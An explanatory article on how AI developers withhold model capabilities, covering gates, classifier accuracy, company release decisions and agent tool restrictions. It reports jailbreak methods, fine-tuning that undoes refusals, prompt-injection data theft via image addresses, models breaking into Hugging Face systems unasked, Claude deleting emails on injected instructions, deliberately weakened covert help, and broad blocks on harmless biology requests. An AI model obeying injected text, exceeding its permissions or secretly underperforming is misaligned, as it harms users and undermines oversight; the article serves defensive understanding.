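# Releasing an AI Model with Some Capabilities Withheld

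## What it means to withhold part of a model

Developers of artificial intelligence (AI) often release a model but block users from some of its capabilities, usually because they fear misuse. For example, a chatbot may be able to copy a voice from a short recording, identify a stranger in a photograph, or find an unknown flaw in software, and the company that sells it may block any of these abilities.

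The practice depends on the difference between a model and the product around it. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) defines a model as a program that processes inputs to perform tasks, and a system as one or more models combined with other parts, such as a chat window. A model's abilities lie in its weights, the numbers set during training, but what a user can do also depends on the rest of the system, including its buttons, filters and account settings.

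OpenAI's GPT-4o, from 2024, shows how far a model's abilities can differ from those its product offers. A system card is the report a developer publishes with a model on its tests, risks and safeguards. According to OpenAI's *GPT-4o System Card* (2024), one neural network takes in any mix of text, sound, images and video and produces any mix of text, sound and images. (Each of these kinds of input or output is a modality.) The card also describes rare cases in testing in which the model imitated the user's voice unprompted. These cases show that the weights could copy voices, but the product offered only a few preset ones, which OpenAI had made with voice actors.

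A gate is any measure that keeps users from a capability that the released model has or that someone could easily add to it. The second case covers tools such as a web browser, which can be added to a model with a small piece of ordinary software.

Holding back a whole model is a different decision from withholding some of its capabilities. In April 2026 the AI company Anthropic released a model named Claude Mythos Preview only to a limited group of cyber defenders and providers of critical software. Two months later it put a model of the same class, Claude Fable 5, on general sale with gates on a few subjects. Axios' *Anthropic releases Mythos-level model for general use* (2026) notes that a small group received the same underlying model with some safeguards lifted. Delaying a model's release blocks good and bad uses alike, while a gate is meant to block only the bad ones and can stay in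 place for as long as the developer likes.

Ordinary content rules, which limit what a model may say, are also different from withholding a skill. OpenAI blocked erotic and violent speech from GPT-4o, but the model could still talk about other things. OpenAI also limited GPT-4o to preset voices whatever the words were, which withheld the skill of speaking in other voices. The distinction is not sharp, because a broad enough content rule can also withhold a skill. A rule against bomb recipes still lets a model answer other chemistry questions, but a filter that stops most chemistry questions in effect withholds the model's skill in chemistry.

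Most of the capabilities that developers gate are dual-use, meaning that they have both legitimate and harmful uses. For example, the same question can help a security engineer repair a program or help a thief break into it. Gating such a capability therefore makes the model less useful to honest users. Whether that is justified depends partly on uplift, which is how much more someone can do with the model than with the tools they already have. Researchers measure uplift by giving one group the model and another group a baseline, such as ordinary internet access, and comparing how well each does the same task. If the two groups do equally well, gating that task adds little safety.

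### Origins of the idea

*Structured Access* (Shevlane, 2022) gave an early general account of the practice. Until then, AI researchers had argued mostly about which papers, code and trained models to publish and which to keep private. Shevlane observed that a trained model is both a file that people can copy and alter and a tool that they can use without having the file. Under structured access, a developer keeps the file private but lets people use the model in certain ways.

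Withholding part of a model takes two sets of controls. Use controls determine who may use the model and for what. Modification and reproduction controls stop people from altering or rebuilding the model to get around the use controls. Shevlane thought developers needed both, because a restriction does little if the user can retrain the model to remove it.

Two earlier releases show why withholding information alone works badly. Researchers at Microsoft worried that their chatbot DialoGPT gave offensive replies, so they published it without the last piece of code it needed to produce text. The chatbot was useless without that code, but anyone who found a substitute online had the whole thing. OpenAI at first shared only the smaller versions of its 2019 language model GPT-2, hoping they would write less convincing fake news, but they were also worse at everything else. OpenAI could be more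 selective with GPT-3, which ran on servers that users could reach only through an interface. It allowed uses such as pulling keywords from a passage, banned spam, and judged social media posts case by case. It could also watch for violations and change the rules later.

One objection is that this gives the companies a great deal of power. Shevlane replied that governments or independent bodies could set the rules of access, and that giving out free copies would not distribute power in the relevant sense, because each person who downloads a model gains the freedom to use it but no say over how others use it. This answers the objection only where governments or independent bodies have set such rules.

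O'Brien, Ee and Williams (2023), in *Deployment Corrections*, took up what happens after release. Tests beforehand miss some dangers, they argued, and people keep finding ways to make a released model more capable, for instance by connecting it to new tools. They proposed that developers prepare a set of restrictions to impose when trouble appears:

- blocking particular users, or admitting only approved ones;
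- capping how often people can use the model;
- restricting capabilities or features, for instance by filtering outputs;
- forbidding certain uses, or cutting the model's access to tools;
- shutting the model down.

The range is useful because a full shutdown breaks the products that customers have built on a model, which gives a company a strong reason to hesitate. A narrower restriction is easier to order quickly. *Adapting cybersecurity frameworks to manage frontier AI risks* (2024) later treated these measures as one layer of defence in depth, which combines several safeguards so that others remain when one fails. O'Brien and colleagues also saw that a company that restricts its model may lose ground to a less careful competitor, an obstacle that no technique removes.

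### Where a gate can sit

There are six main places for a gate between the user and the weights. Roughly from the outside in, they are:

1. A missing tool or interface. A model with no web browser can write out a web address but cannot open the page.
2. A limit on outputs. While GPT-4o spoke, a separate program compared the voice with the chosen preset and cut the speech off if they did not match.
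3. A classifier on requests. A classifier is a separate, usually smaller AI system that labels requests or outputs as allowed or not. The ones on Claude Fable 5 pick out requests about hacking, biology and chemistry, which then go to a weaker model.
4. An account rule. Google's cloud service for analysing images could recognise the faces of certain celebrities, but Shevlane notes that Google limited which customers could use the feature.
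5. A trained refusal. The developer trains the model itself to decline, as OpenAI did with GPT-4V, a version of GPT-4 that accepts images: by the count in OpenAI's *GPT-4V(ision) System Card* (2023), it declined more than 98% of requests to identify people in photographs.
6. An omission from the weights. The developer keeps certain material out of the training data, so that the model never learns the skill well. A model that has read no virology papers will probably be a poorer guide to virology.

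A trained refusal can look like a missing capability from the outside, since the user gets no answer either way. The difference is whether the capability remains in the weights. Developers commonly train refusals with reinforcement learning from human feedback, which rewards the kinds of answer people rate highly. O'Brien and colleagues point out that this method steers a model away from dangerous outputs without removing the underlying ability. Researchers have also tried to make finished models "unlearn" a subject through extra training. Bengio and colleagues report that this can make models much safer, but that nobody has yet found a way to do it robustly.

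A developer can often block the same use of a model at different points. To keep a language model from being used to diagnose patients, a developer could remove medical text from its training data, or could vet customers and turn away those who want it for diagnosis. Shevlane uses this example to show how much a rule about users can do. Removing the text would also deprive students and translators of the model's medical knowledge. Vetting avoids this, but the developer has to know who its customers are and monitor what they do. A developer can also combine methods. OpenAI trained GPT-4o to keep to its preset voices and also ran the output check in case the training failed.

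### Jailbreaks and fine-tuning

One of the two main ways people get around gates is a jailbreak, which is a prompt or series of prompts that gets past a model's safeguards. Bengio and colleagues describe jailbreaks that put the request in Morse code, ask in a language that is scarce in the training data, or split a forbidden task into innocent-looking questions asked in separate conversations. OpenAI found that instructions can also be placed in a screenshot, where a filter that searches only typed text can't detect them. Leading models now resist most of the known tricks, but people keep finding new ones. One public effort collected more than 60,000 successful attacks.

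Jailbreaks can defeat safeguards that depend on reading the user's words or the model's answer. They can get a model to answer a request it was trained to refuse, disguise a request so that a classifier passes it, or get the model to disguise its answer so that an output filter passes it. A prompt cannot connect a missing tool, though the user can sometimes do the missing step by hand. It also cannot recover knowledge that the weights do not hold, though a user who has some of the missing facts can paste them in. People can get around account rules by stealing or sharing accounts. In an invented scenario that O'Brien and colleagues use to illustrate their proposals, a company under attack cuts off even its approved customers for fear that the attackers will hack into those customers' accounts.

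Fine-tuning is further training of a finished model on a smaller set of examples. It changes the weights, so training on examples of a model complying with harmful requests can undo a trained refusal. Fine-tuning can also restore an omitted skill, though this may take more work because the model has to be taught it. *ANOLE* (2024) describes how fine-tuning added image generation to the public version of Meta's Chameleon model, which had been released without it. Fine-tuning does not affect account rules or classifiers on the developer's own servers. Some developers sell fine-tuning as a service, and they can inspect the training examples and keep those rules and classifiers in place around the altered model.

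When a model has open weights, however, anyone can download them and run the model on a private machine without the developer's classifiers, output filters or account rules, and can attach any tool. Four of the six gates disappear without an attack, leaving only the trained refusal and the omission, the two that fine-tuning can alter. Shevlane describes attempts to protect downloaded models, such as encrypting the weights or adding extra ones that ruin the model's performance if anyone changes them, but calls the effort an uphill struggle.

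Open weights let researchers study a model closely, small firms adapt it to neglected languages, and users keep sensitive data on their own computers. But Bengio and colleagues stress that a release is irreversible. A hosting site can take a model down, which will stop many casual users, but copies survive elsewhere. By contrast, a developer who finds a flaw in the access restrictions on its own servers can fix it for every user at once.

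### Measuring a gate's accuracy

A gate that sorts requests can go wrong by letting through something disallowed or by blocking something harmless. The second mistake is a false positive. Suppose that a classifier reads 10,000 requests, of which 100 are truly disallowed (the numbers are invented):

| | Blocked | Let through | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Disallowed requests | 95 | 5 | 100 |
| Harmless requests | 190 | 9,710 | 9,900 |
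| Total | 285 | 9,715 | 10,000 |

Recall is the share of truly disallowed requests that the classifier catches, here 95 out of 100, or 95%. Precision is the share of blocked requests that are truly disallowed, here 95 out of 285, or 33%. The 190 false positives are less than 2% of the harmless requests but two thirds of the blocked ones, because harmless requests are so much more common. If half of the 10,000 requests were disallowed, the same error rates would give a precision of about 98%. A precision figure from a test therefore applies to real use only if the test contains a realistic mix of requests.

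OpenAI reported that the voice check on GPT-4o had 100% recall and 96% precision in English. In the company's own test samples, the check missed nothing, and about one in 25 of its alarms was false. Recall may be lower against people who study the check in order to beat it.

Developers can usually reduce one kind of mistake by accepting more of the other. A classifier typically gives each request a score, and the developer chooses the score at which blocking begins. A lower threshold catches more disallowed requests but also stops more harmless ones. Better training can reduce both kinds of mistake. OpenAI taught GPT-4o to refuse requests to identify a speaker by voice, but to answer when the recording was a famous quotation. Between an early version and the released one, correct refusals rose from 83% to 98% of the requests it should have refused, and correct answers rose from 70% to 83%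 of those it should have answered.

Companies do not always publish figures of this kind. Anthropic deliberately set the classifiers on Claude Fable 5 to be cautious, and says they intervene in fewer than 5% of sessions on average. That figure includes justified interventions, so the share of sessions with a false positive can be no higher, but it is not enough to calculate the classifiers' precision or recall.

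## How developers decide what to withhold

The large AI companies follow roughly the same steps when they decide whether to withhold a capability:

1. Test the model without its safeguards, to find out what it can do.
2. Compare the results with a risk threshold, and with what people can already do using other tools.
3. Choose a restriction, which may be a block on a few tasks or a delay to the whole release.
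4. Test the restriction, by attacking it and by counting the harmless requests it stops.
5. Set conditions for loosening or lifting it.

Developers test models without safeguards because a model may be able to answer questions it refuses. One of OpenAI's tests has 60 multiple-choice questions about practical difficulties in making a biological weapon, and the company considers a score above 80%, the experts' consensus score, concerning. According to OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), the model scored 63%, but it refused many of the questions. When OpenAI counted every refusal as a correct answer, the score rose to 90%. If the model had answered every question, its score would probably have been between these two figures, since it might have got some of the refused questions wrong.

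Another method is to test a "helpful-only" version of the model, which has no safeguards. Anthropic gave specialists such a version of Claude Mythos 5.1, its September 2026 model, and asked them to develop plans for a chemical or biological attack. The specialists rated the model's help from 0 (no better than textbooks or a simple web search) to 4 (as good as a world-leading expert). Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) reports that the biologists' median rating was 2, meaning the model saves an expert meaningful time. Two chemists found it comparable to a knowledgeable specialist but a third gave it 0, so the company still has to make a judgement.

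The decision to withhold a capability depends partly on what other tools can do, so it can change even when the model stays the same. Anthropic illustrates this with Log4Shell, a serious flaw in widely used software that became public in December 2021. A jailbreak that led a model to find the flaw would have been dangerous when no other tool could find it. Every security scanner now detects Log4Shell, so the same jailbreak would give an attacker nothing new. After someone reported a way past the cyber safeguards on Claude Fable 5, Anthropic compared it with other models and found that many less capable ones, including OpenAI's GPT-5.5, could identify the same flaws.

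### OpenAI's decision on GPT-6 Astra

OpenAI takes its thresholds from its Preparedness Framework, a policy that it first published in December 2023. The upper two levels are High and Critical. A model reaches Critical for cybersecurity if it meets either of two conditions:

- It can find flaws and develop working zero-day exploits, of all severity levels, in many well-protected critical systems without human help. An exploit is a way of using a flaw to attack a system, and "zero-day" means that the software's makers do not yet know about the flaw.
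- It can devise a new strategy for attacking well-protected targets and carry it out from start to finish, given only a general goal.

OpenAI acted before it was sure that Astra had reached this level. On 7 August, it announced in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) that it could not rule out a Critical rating. It paused internal work on Astra that did not yet meet stricter security rules, and it began monitoring everything the model did as an agent.

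The first strong evidence came from ExploitBench, a set of 41 known flaws in V8, the part of the Chrome browser that runs JavaScript. Astra got a perfect score, but OpenAI suspected that some of the flaws were in its training data. In one task, Astra failed to exploit the assigned flaw, then recalled a different one and used it instead. OpenAI built a new test from 20 serious V8 flaws that had become public after Astra's training data ended. Astra succeeded far more often than its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, and also found and used two previously unknown flaws.

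OpenAI's experts then tested Astra on a browser and an operating system that both had strong protections. According to OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026), the model built an attack that ran commands on the host computer as soon as the browser opened a certain file. On the operating system, it combined several flaws to give an ordinary user full control of the machine.

The first condition describes results of this kind, but it requires "many" critical systems, and the expert tests covered one browser and one operating system. Another test gives some idea of how broad Astra's abilities are. Astra broke into 10 of 22 pieces of software modelled on parts of OpenAI's internal systems, while GPT-5.6 Sol broke into one. All but one of the flaws in that test were zero-days. OpenAI still had to judge whether these results together qualified as Critical, and on 1 September it announced that they did.

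The rating did not require OpenAI to keep the model private. The company delayed parts of Astra's development and release for several weeks while it strengthened the safeguards, then released the model to the public on 3 September with limits. Android Central's *OpenAI launches GPT-6 Astra with hacking risks in check* describes a public version that can review code for security but blocks the creation of exploits. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) adds that the model refuses a wider range of requests from users the company has flagged as potentially high-risk.

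Only a small group of testers received the strongest cyber features of OpenAI's Astra model. The group includes the US government and organisations that protect critical infrastructure, though OpenAI declined to name the organisations (Forlini, 2026, *OpenAI to limit access to Astra model's advanced cyber features*).

Limiting what users can ask for addresses only misuse. OpenAI's policy also required protection against Astra attacking a system without being asked. This was a real concern because other OpenAI models had broken into the systems of the AI company Hugging Face during a test in July. OpenAI trained Astra to respect security restrictions more reliably and added monitors that can stop the model mid-task.

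OpenAI tested the restriction on misuse with a set of jailbreaks that ask for forbidden help with hacking. Astra refused 91.5% of them, compared with 59% for GPT-5.6 Sol. Forlini notes that Astra complied with the other 8.5%. Jailbreaks should succeed less often against the finished product, because OpenAI also runs classifiers and watches for suspicious accounts. But an attacker can try many times and needs only one useful answer.

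OpenAI told reporters that it would loosen the limits by admitting more defenders, through a programme called Daybreak Blue, once it was confident that Astra had "the right calibration". It gave no error rate or date by which outsiders could judge whether it had met that condition.

### Biology and chemistry in Claude Fable 5

Anthropic had long blocked only a narrow set of questions about biological weapons. But when it released Claude Fable 5 in June 2026, it sent most requests about biology and chemistry to a weaker model, Claude Opus 4.8. Its reasons were that well-resourced groups might want the model's help with very dangerous research, and that AI models had become better at real scientific work.

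Its main example of this improvement was a test on adeno-associated viruses (AAVs). AAVs do not cause disease, and gene therapies often use them to carry DNA into a patient's cells. Scientists who alter an AAV's protein shell need to know whether the new version will still assemble. The ability to predict this could also help someone design a dangerous virus.

Anthropic described the test in its system card for Fable 5's successor. The model receives 1,000 unpublished, altered shell sequences from the biotechnology company Dyno Therapeutics and estimates the probability that each shell will assemble. In the most basic version, it has no examples with known answers and can submit its estimates only once. Anthropic considers the result notable if the model does better than a simple use of ESM-2, an AI model built for proteins. The model behind Fable 5 beat such specialised models by reasoning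 from what it knew of biology, though Anthropic had not trained it for the task.

That is still far from designing a weapon. Anthropic calls shell assembly the simplest viral trait to predict in this setting. It treats the test as an early indicator, because a model would need this skill and many others to design viruses. Anthropic has no human scores on the test, so it cannot tell whether the model does better than a trained virologist.

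OpenAI uses a similar test from the same company but sets a higher bar. Astra received 5,000 sequences with known results and had to rank 1,100 others by how well they would assemble. OpenAI scored the ranking by its correlation with the laboratory results, with 1 meaning perfect agreement. A simple use of ESM-2 scored 0.288 and Astra scored 0.528, but OpenAI's provisional threshold for concern was 0.600. So although Astra beat the specialised model, OpenAI did not judge it dangerous enough for the highest biology rating. The two developers' set-ups differ too much to compare their models, but a developer's choice of threshold clearly affects what it concludes from a test like this.

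Anthropic chose its broad restriction as a precaution; its thresholds did not automatically require it. Its policy sets two thresholds for chemical and biological weapons. A model crosses the lower one if it can significantly help people with basic technical training make a known type of weapon, and the higher one if it can replace the rare experts needed to develop a new type. Anthropic treated the model behind Fable 5 as having crossed only the lower threshold. It had treated earlier models the same way but restricted this one more widely.

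Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (August 2026) explains why the company began by blocking nearly all biology. Harmful and beneficial research can look alike. For example, scientists who make a live vaccine have to grow the germ it protects against, and the blood pressure drug captopril came from work on toxic parts of snake venom. Someone with bad intentions can also present a dangerous task as ordinary research. Anthropic estimated that waiting for a classifier that could better tell the difference would have delayed the whole model by weeks or months, so it released the model with the broad block in place to let people in other fields use it at once.

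The August update let Fable 5 answer many more everyday questions, such as what a lab result means or how a part of the body works, and help healthcare professionals with more clinical tasks. Requests about virology, toxicology and molecular design still went to a weaker model, by then Claude Opus 5. Anthropic acknowledged that Fable 5 was therefore not yet usable for professional biology research or drug development. It planned to serve professionals in those fields by verifying who they were.

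In Anthropic's tests, the update cut the number of biology requests that went to the weaker model by about 85%. If the new classifier still catches nearly everything harmful or dual-use that the old one caught, then at most roughly 15% of the biology requests redirected at launch were harmful or dual-use by Anthropic's own standard. That is a heavy burden on biology users, though they could still get an answer from Opus.

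### Four categories of cyber use

For hacking, Anthropic drew finer distinctions. It sorted requests mainly by whether attackers or defenders gain more from the answer, and published the resulting categories after Fable 5's launch:

| Category | Examples | Treatment in Fable 5 |
|---|---|---|
| Prohibited use | Ransomware, sabotage of power or water systems, hiding from antivirus software | Block |
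| High-risk dual use | Breaking into systems to test them, writing exploits, finding flaws that other available models would miss | Block until Anthropic can better limit access to trustworthy users |
| Low-risk dual use | Scanning public systems, finding flaws that other tools can already find | Allow in principle, but block a large share as a precaution |
| Benign use | Writing secure code, installing security updates, analysing malicious software | Allow, apart from mistakes |

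Anthropic calls the precaution in the third row a safety margin, meaning a range of probably harmless requests that a classifier is set to block so that it misses fewer harmful ones. Anthropic made the margin wider for Fable 5 than for its earlier models.

Developers cannot decide every case by weighing the benefit to attackers against the benefit to defenders. Defenders regularly use some of the techniques in the prohibited category, such as hiding from antivirus software, to test whether their own systems would detect them. Anthropic prohibits these techniques anyway because they could do great harm and often appear in real attacks. In the high-risk category, a professional tester and a criminal may need the same help, and the difference is whether the system's owner has agreed. A classifier that reads only the request usually can't check that, so Anthropic tied lifting these blocks to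 better control over who has access.

Finding flaws was the hardest activity to classify, because attackers and defenders both depend on it. Anthropic at first tried to divide it by difficulty. Fable 5 was meant to help find flaws that other widely available models could find, but not those that only top experts would normally find.

Katie Moussouris, a security specialist, thinks attempts to separate attack from defence in cybersecurity are misguided. In a passage that Willison (2026) quotes, she describes defenders' daily work as a loop of finding a flaw, fixing it and testing the fix. She argues that a model that loses the ability to help with this also gets worse at repairing software. Her objection is strongest against blocks on finding and fixing flaws. It is weaker against a block on writing complete exploits, because a defender can often confirm a repair with a much simpler test.

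Anthropic moved part of the way towards this view with Fable 5.1 in September 2026. The new model will look for flaws in source code for any user, but still not in binaries. Source code is the readable text that programmers write, and a compiler turns it into a binary, the machine instructions that people install and run. A program's maintainers normally have its source code, while someone attacking another company's product often has only the binary. Anthropic therefore expects requests about source code to come mostly from defenders, and requests about binaries to come more often from attackers.

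The rule will sometimes help attackers and sometimes block legitimate users. Anyone, including an attacker, can read the source code of open-source software. Anthropic accepts that some people have innocent reasons to search a binary, and a company might well want to check a product whose source code it can't see. But the new rule is more practical than the old one because a classifier can often detect whether a user has supplied source code or a binary, while it may be unable to predict how hard a flaw will be to find.

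Anthropic's test results also support treating finding flaws differently from exploiting them. In one test, models look for flaws in fully updated open-source programs and then try to exploit what they find. Mythos 5.1, which is Fable 5.1 with fewer safeguards, found a flaw in 78.7% of trials, and Claude Opus 5, which any user could already use to search source code, found one in 79.4%. Letting the public find such flaws with the new model would therefore give attackers little that they did not already have. But Mythos 5.1 reached the top score, which requires hijacking the program, on 17 targets, compared with 4 for Opus 5, so letting the public write exploits with it would help attackers considerably more.

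According to Anthropic's *Made with Fable 5.1*, the cyber safeguards now interrupt users of its coding tool about 60% less often per session. Writing exploits, breaking into systems to test them and searching binaries remain blocked for the general public. Anthropic's *Bringing the cybersecurity capabilities of Claude Mythos 5 to more defenders* describes another way to loosen a restriction, by giving people only a particular result, such as a repair for a flaw. This is less risky than direct access because the user cannot steer the model towards an attack.

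### What safety frameworks require

Under their safety frameworks, companies generally have to reduce a risk before release but can choose how. Under OpenAI's framework, a model rated Critical needs safeguards during development as well as at release, and the company may release it if the safeguards "sufficiently minimize" the risk of severe harm. Blocking a feature can meet that standard, but if no available restriction does, the company has to delay the release.

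Anthropic has two such documents. Its Responsible Scaling Policy commits it to test its models against thresholds for catastrophic risk and to publish the findings. Its Frontier Compliance Framework describes how the company meets legal obligations, including California's law on frontier AI and the European Union's AI Act. The framework defines two tiers of cyber risk. A Tier 1 model gives meaningful technical help with known kinds of attack but depends on people for large operations. A Tier 2 model can run whole operations by itself and develop new methods of attack. The tiers guide which safeguards Anthropic must have ready before a broad release.

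Anthropic placed Mythos 5.1 in Tier 1, the lower tier, whereas OpenAI gave Astra its highest rating. The companies define their levels differently, so one cannot tell from the ratings alone which model is more dangerous. Despite the different ratings, both companies gave the public a similar product, a model that helps secure code but will not write exploits. This is partly because Anthropic does not wait for a model to cross a threshold before adding restrictions. It noted that Mythos 5.1 was getting closer to Tier 2 and restricted it more than it considered strictly necessary.

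The September 2025 version of Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework puts more weight on the procedure for approving a release. When a model reaches what the company calls a critical capability level, staff develop safeguards and write a safety case, a structured argument that the remaining risk is acceptable. The safeguards may include safety training, monitoring and checks on who the users are. The model can go on general release only after an internal governance body accepts the safety case.

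The EU's July 2025 code of practice for general-purpose AI deals most directly with the choice between restricting a model and holding it back. Companies sign it voluntarily to show that they comply with the AI Act. Those that sign its chapter on safety agree to go ahead with a model only if they find its most serious risks acceptable. Otherwise, they must take measures such as adding safeguards, restricting the release, or keeping the model off the market. The code's examples of safeguards include filtering requests and answers, training the model to refuse, and starting with a small number of vetted users.

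All of these rules allow a company to release a dangerous model with some features blocked, if the blocks are strong enough. The company is the first to judge whether they are, and it stands to earn money from the release.

### Motives other than safety

Developers withhold features for legal reasons as well as for safety. Legal exposure matters most for features that specific laws cover, such as recognising faces or making sexual images of real people. It also has some influence on the restrictions in this section, since Anthropic's compliance framework exists to satisfy regulators. A company can have both motives at once, because many of these laws are meant to prevent the same harms.

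Some limits exist because models take a lot of computing power to run, and Anthropic has been open about this. When it launched Fable 5, it planned to include the model in ordinary subscriptions only until 22 June, and then to charge separately until it had enough capacity. That limit applied regardless of subject. Saving computing power is a less likely reason for blocking particular subjects, because safeguards also use computing power. OpenAI says that monitoring Astra's use of tools takes a significant amount.

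Suspicion of a commercial motive is more serious when a restriction also hinders competitors. Fable 5 was released with limits on its use for developing other advanced language models. Anthropic's terms already barred customers from using Claude to build competing models. At first the company enforced the limits by having the model give less effective help without telling the user, which it expected to affect about 0.03% of traffic. It argued that enforcement through the model would avoid helping "the actors most willing to violate these terms". Willison (2026), a software developer who writes about AI, thought this was the first time Anthropic had announced such hidden interference, and he was sceptical of the justification. A revised system card from Anthropic describes a switch to an Opus model instead, as with the restrictions on biology and hacking. This addressed the secrecy, but the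 restriction still protects Anthropic's business.

The same mixture of motives applies to blocking distillation, which means training one model on a stronger model's answers. Anthropic blocks large-scale attempts to distill Fable 5, arguing that the copies could spread the model's dangerous skills without its safeguards. That concern is reasonable, but a company that cared only about market share would also want to block distillation.

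Withheld features can also bring in money directly. Forlini reports that OpenAI regards cyber defence sales as a critical source of revenue, and cyber defence customers are the ones who most want Astra's restricted features. A company in this position has a reason to reserve its best tools for approved buyers. Anthropic's prices are some evidence against the simple theory that companies withhold features to charge more for them, since at launch it charged the same rate per unit of text for the restricted Mythos 5 as for the public Fable 5. It could still profit in other ways, such as by attracting large customers who then buy other services.

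Reputation and competition mostly push companies to release a model with features blocked rather than hold it back. Chris Boehm, an executive at the security company Zero Networks, told SC Media that being first to market with a model like Fable 5 mattered to Anthropic, though he credited the company with working out how to release it without being reckless. Anthropic predicted that other companies could release comparable models with fewer protections within six to twelve months. It said it aimed to release Fable 5 as soon as it safely could, even if the safeguards were too broad at first. A company that wanted only to be first would also have had reason to choose broad restrictions over a delay, so it is impossible to tell Anthropic's motive from that choice alone.

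## Withholding tools and permissions from AI agents

An AI agent is a model that uses tools, such as a web browser, an email account or a program that runs code, to work through a task in many steps. A developer who withholds a tool does not have to rely on a model or classifier to judge each request correctly, as they would when blocking dangerous questions about hacking or virology.

### How a model uses a tool

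A language model only produces text, so using a tool takes four steps:

1. The developer's software gives the model a list of tools and explains how to ask for each one.
2. The model writes a request in a fixed format, such as the name of the browser tool and a web address.
3. Ordinary software reads the request and decides whether to carry it out.
4. If it does, it adds the result, such as the text of the page, to the conversation, and the model continues from there.

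If the developer has not connected a browser, no program will act on the model's request, and a jailbreak can't supply the missing program.

A ban that exists only in the model's instructions is much weaker. If the developer connects a browser and tells the model not to use it, the software will still open any page the model requests. The model may request one because of a jailbreak, a misleading web page, or its own persistence with a difficult task.

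Developers can also give an agent a tool but have software check each request to use it. The software may apply a fixed rule, such as a list of permitted sites, or it may use a classifier or ask the user to decide. A fixed rule produces the same result however persuasive the request is.

OpenAI used both software and training to restrict ChatGPT agent, which it launched in July 2025. According to OpenAI's *ChatGPT Agent System Card* (2025), software blocked code that the agent ran from fetching anything from the internet except images and certain datasets. OpenAI trained the model to ask the user before actions such as buying something or sending an email. In tests, the model asked 91% of the time when it should have, though OpenAI considers this an underestimate. For the most serious actions, such as payments, it asked at least 99.9% of the time.

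### Prompt injection and the three conditions for data theft

A major reason to withhold tools from agents is prompt injection, in which a third party plants malicious instructions in a web page, file or message that an agent reads. Unlike in a jailbreak, the user is usually the victim.

Willison (2025), in *The lethal trifecta for AI agents*, says the problem arises because models receive the developer's instructions, the user's request and the contents of a web page as one sequence of text, and can't reliably tell which parts to obey. If a user asks only for a summary of a page, but the page contains a sentence telling the model to email the user's private data to a stranger, the model may send the email. By June 2025, Willison had collected dozens of such attacks on products including ChatGPT, Slack and GitHub Copilot Chat.

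Some companies sell filters that they say catch about 95% of these attacks, which Willison considers a failing grade in security. If each attempt had an independent 5% chance of success, an attacker who made 20 attempts would succeed at least once about 64% of the time.

Willison therefore recommends limiting what an agent can do even if an attack gets through. He argues that an attacker can easily steal data from an agent that has all of the following:

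- access to private data;
- exposure to untrusted content, meaning anything an attacker could have written;
- a way to send information out.

An attacker can use prompt injection to steal data from an AI agent only if the agent has access to private data, reads untrusted content that could contain the attacker's instructions, and can send data out. Removing any one of these three conditions prevents the theft, even though nobody has solved prompt injection itself.

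The ways an agent can send data out are easy to overlook. An agent that can't send email may still be able to load an image from the web. The image's address can contain stolen text, which the attacker's server receives when the agent requests the image. A link can leak data in the same way when the user clicks it. Companies that fixed the attacks Willison had collected usually did so by closing a channel of this kind.

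Meta's *Agents Rule of Two* (2025) turns this argument into a design rule for agents. Until researchers can reliably detect prompt injection, an agent should have at most two of three properties in one session: it processes untrusted content, it has access to private data or sensitive systems, and it can communicate externally or change things. If a task needs all three, a person should approve the agent's actions, or the developer should have another reliable check.

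Meta's version is broader because it covers changes as well as communication. This matters because an agent can do harm without sending anything to the attacker. Anthropic's *Piloting Claude for Chrome* describes a test in which Claude read an email, supposedly from the user's employer, with instructions to delete messages for "mailbox hygiene". Claude deleted the user's emails without asking.

### Removing each condition from an email assistant

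Meta illustrates its rule with an imaginary assistant that summarises new email, searches the user's inbox and sends replies. A spam message contains instructions for the assistant to collect the private contents of the inbox and send them to an attacker. The developer can prevent this attack in three ways.

The assistant could read only messages from trusted senders, such as close friends, so that it never sees the spam. The user would then get no help with messages from strangers, who for a business might include most new customers. Some risk would remain, since an attacker could take over a friend's account or a friend could forward a harmful message.

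Alternatively, the developer could cut the assistant off from private data. Meta's example is an assistant that runs in a test environment with no sensitive information. The spam could still mislead it, but it would have nothing valuable to send. This is very safe, but an email assistant that can't read the user's email is of little use.

The third option is to restrict sending. The assistant could write only to trusted recipients, or a person could check each draft before it goes out. The user would lose automatic replies to strangers but keep the summaries and the search. This is probably the smallest loss for most people, but it protects them only if the developer also blocks less obvious ways of sending data out, such as loading pictures.

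An agent can sometimes change its permissions partway through a task. In one of Meta's examples, an agent first searches the internet without access to private data. It then gains access to a company's internal systems but permanently loses the ability to communicate externally. Instructions that an attacker planted on a web page may still be in the conversation, but they can't make the agent send out private data.

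Meta acknowledges that the rule does not prevent an agent's own mistakes or lesser effects of prompt injection, such as a false statement in a summary.

### ChatGPT agent and Lockdown Mode

ChatGPT's memory feature carries information about a user from one conversation to another. OpenAI turned it off for ChatGPT agent at launch so that attackers could not use planted instructions to make the agent leak that information. The company was especially concerned about this risk because the agent could use more tools at once than OpenAI's earlier products.

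OpenAI tested how reliably the model's training made it resist such attacks, without the filters and confirmations around it. The model ignored irrelevant or malicious instructions in 99.5% of artificial examples that used a text browser. When it used a visual browser, it resisted 78% of attempts to steal data already in the conversation and 67% of attempts to steal data it would have had to fetch.

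Turning off memory removed one store of private data, but users could still connect the agent to services such as Google Drive or log it into their email. OpenAI addressed some of the remaining risk with Watch Mode, which paused the agent on sensitive sites if the user became inactive or left the conversation. OpenAI also blocked the agent from some websites associated with harmful or illegal activity.

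In February 2026, OpenAI's *Introducing Lockdown Mode and Elevated Risk labels in ChatGPT* (2026) announced a stricter setting for organisations that closes outbound channels but leaves memory alone. OpenAI began extending it to personal accounts in June. The setting is optional, and OpenAI designed it for people such as executives and security teams. It does not think most users need it.

Lockdown Mode replaces live web browsing with stored copies of pages, so no request leaves OpenAI's network. It turns off agent mode and deep research, a feature that writes long reports from many web sources. ChatGPT also can't download files for analysis, and may not show pictures in its ordinary replies. Users can't give network access to code written in Canvas, ChatGPT's editing panel. With these limits, users lose up-to-date search results and some of ChatGPT's most powerful features.

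As of early December 2026, OpenAI's help page *Lockdown Mode* states that the setting still lets users upload files and doesn't change network access for Codex, OpenAI's coding agent. In workplaces that manage their own accounts, administrators decide which outside apps to allow. OpenAI advises them not to let ChatGPT make changes in an app, even a trusted one, unless they are confident that an attacker couldn't see the result. Posting a comment on a public page, for example, would send information out, just as an email would.

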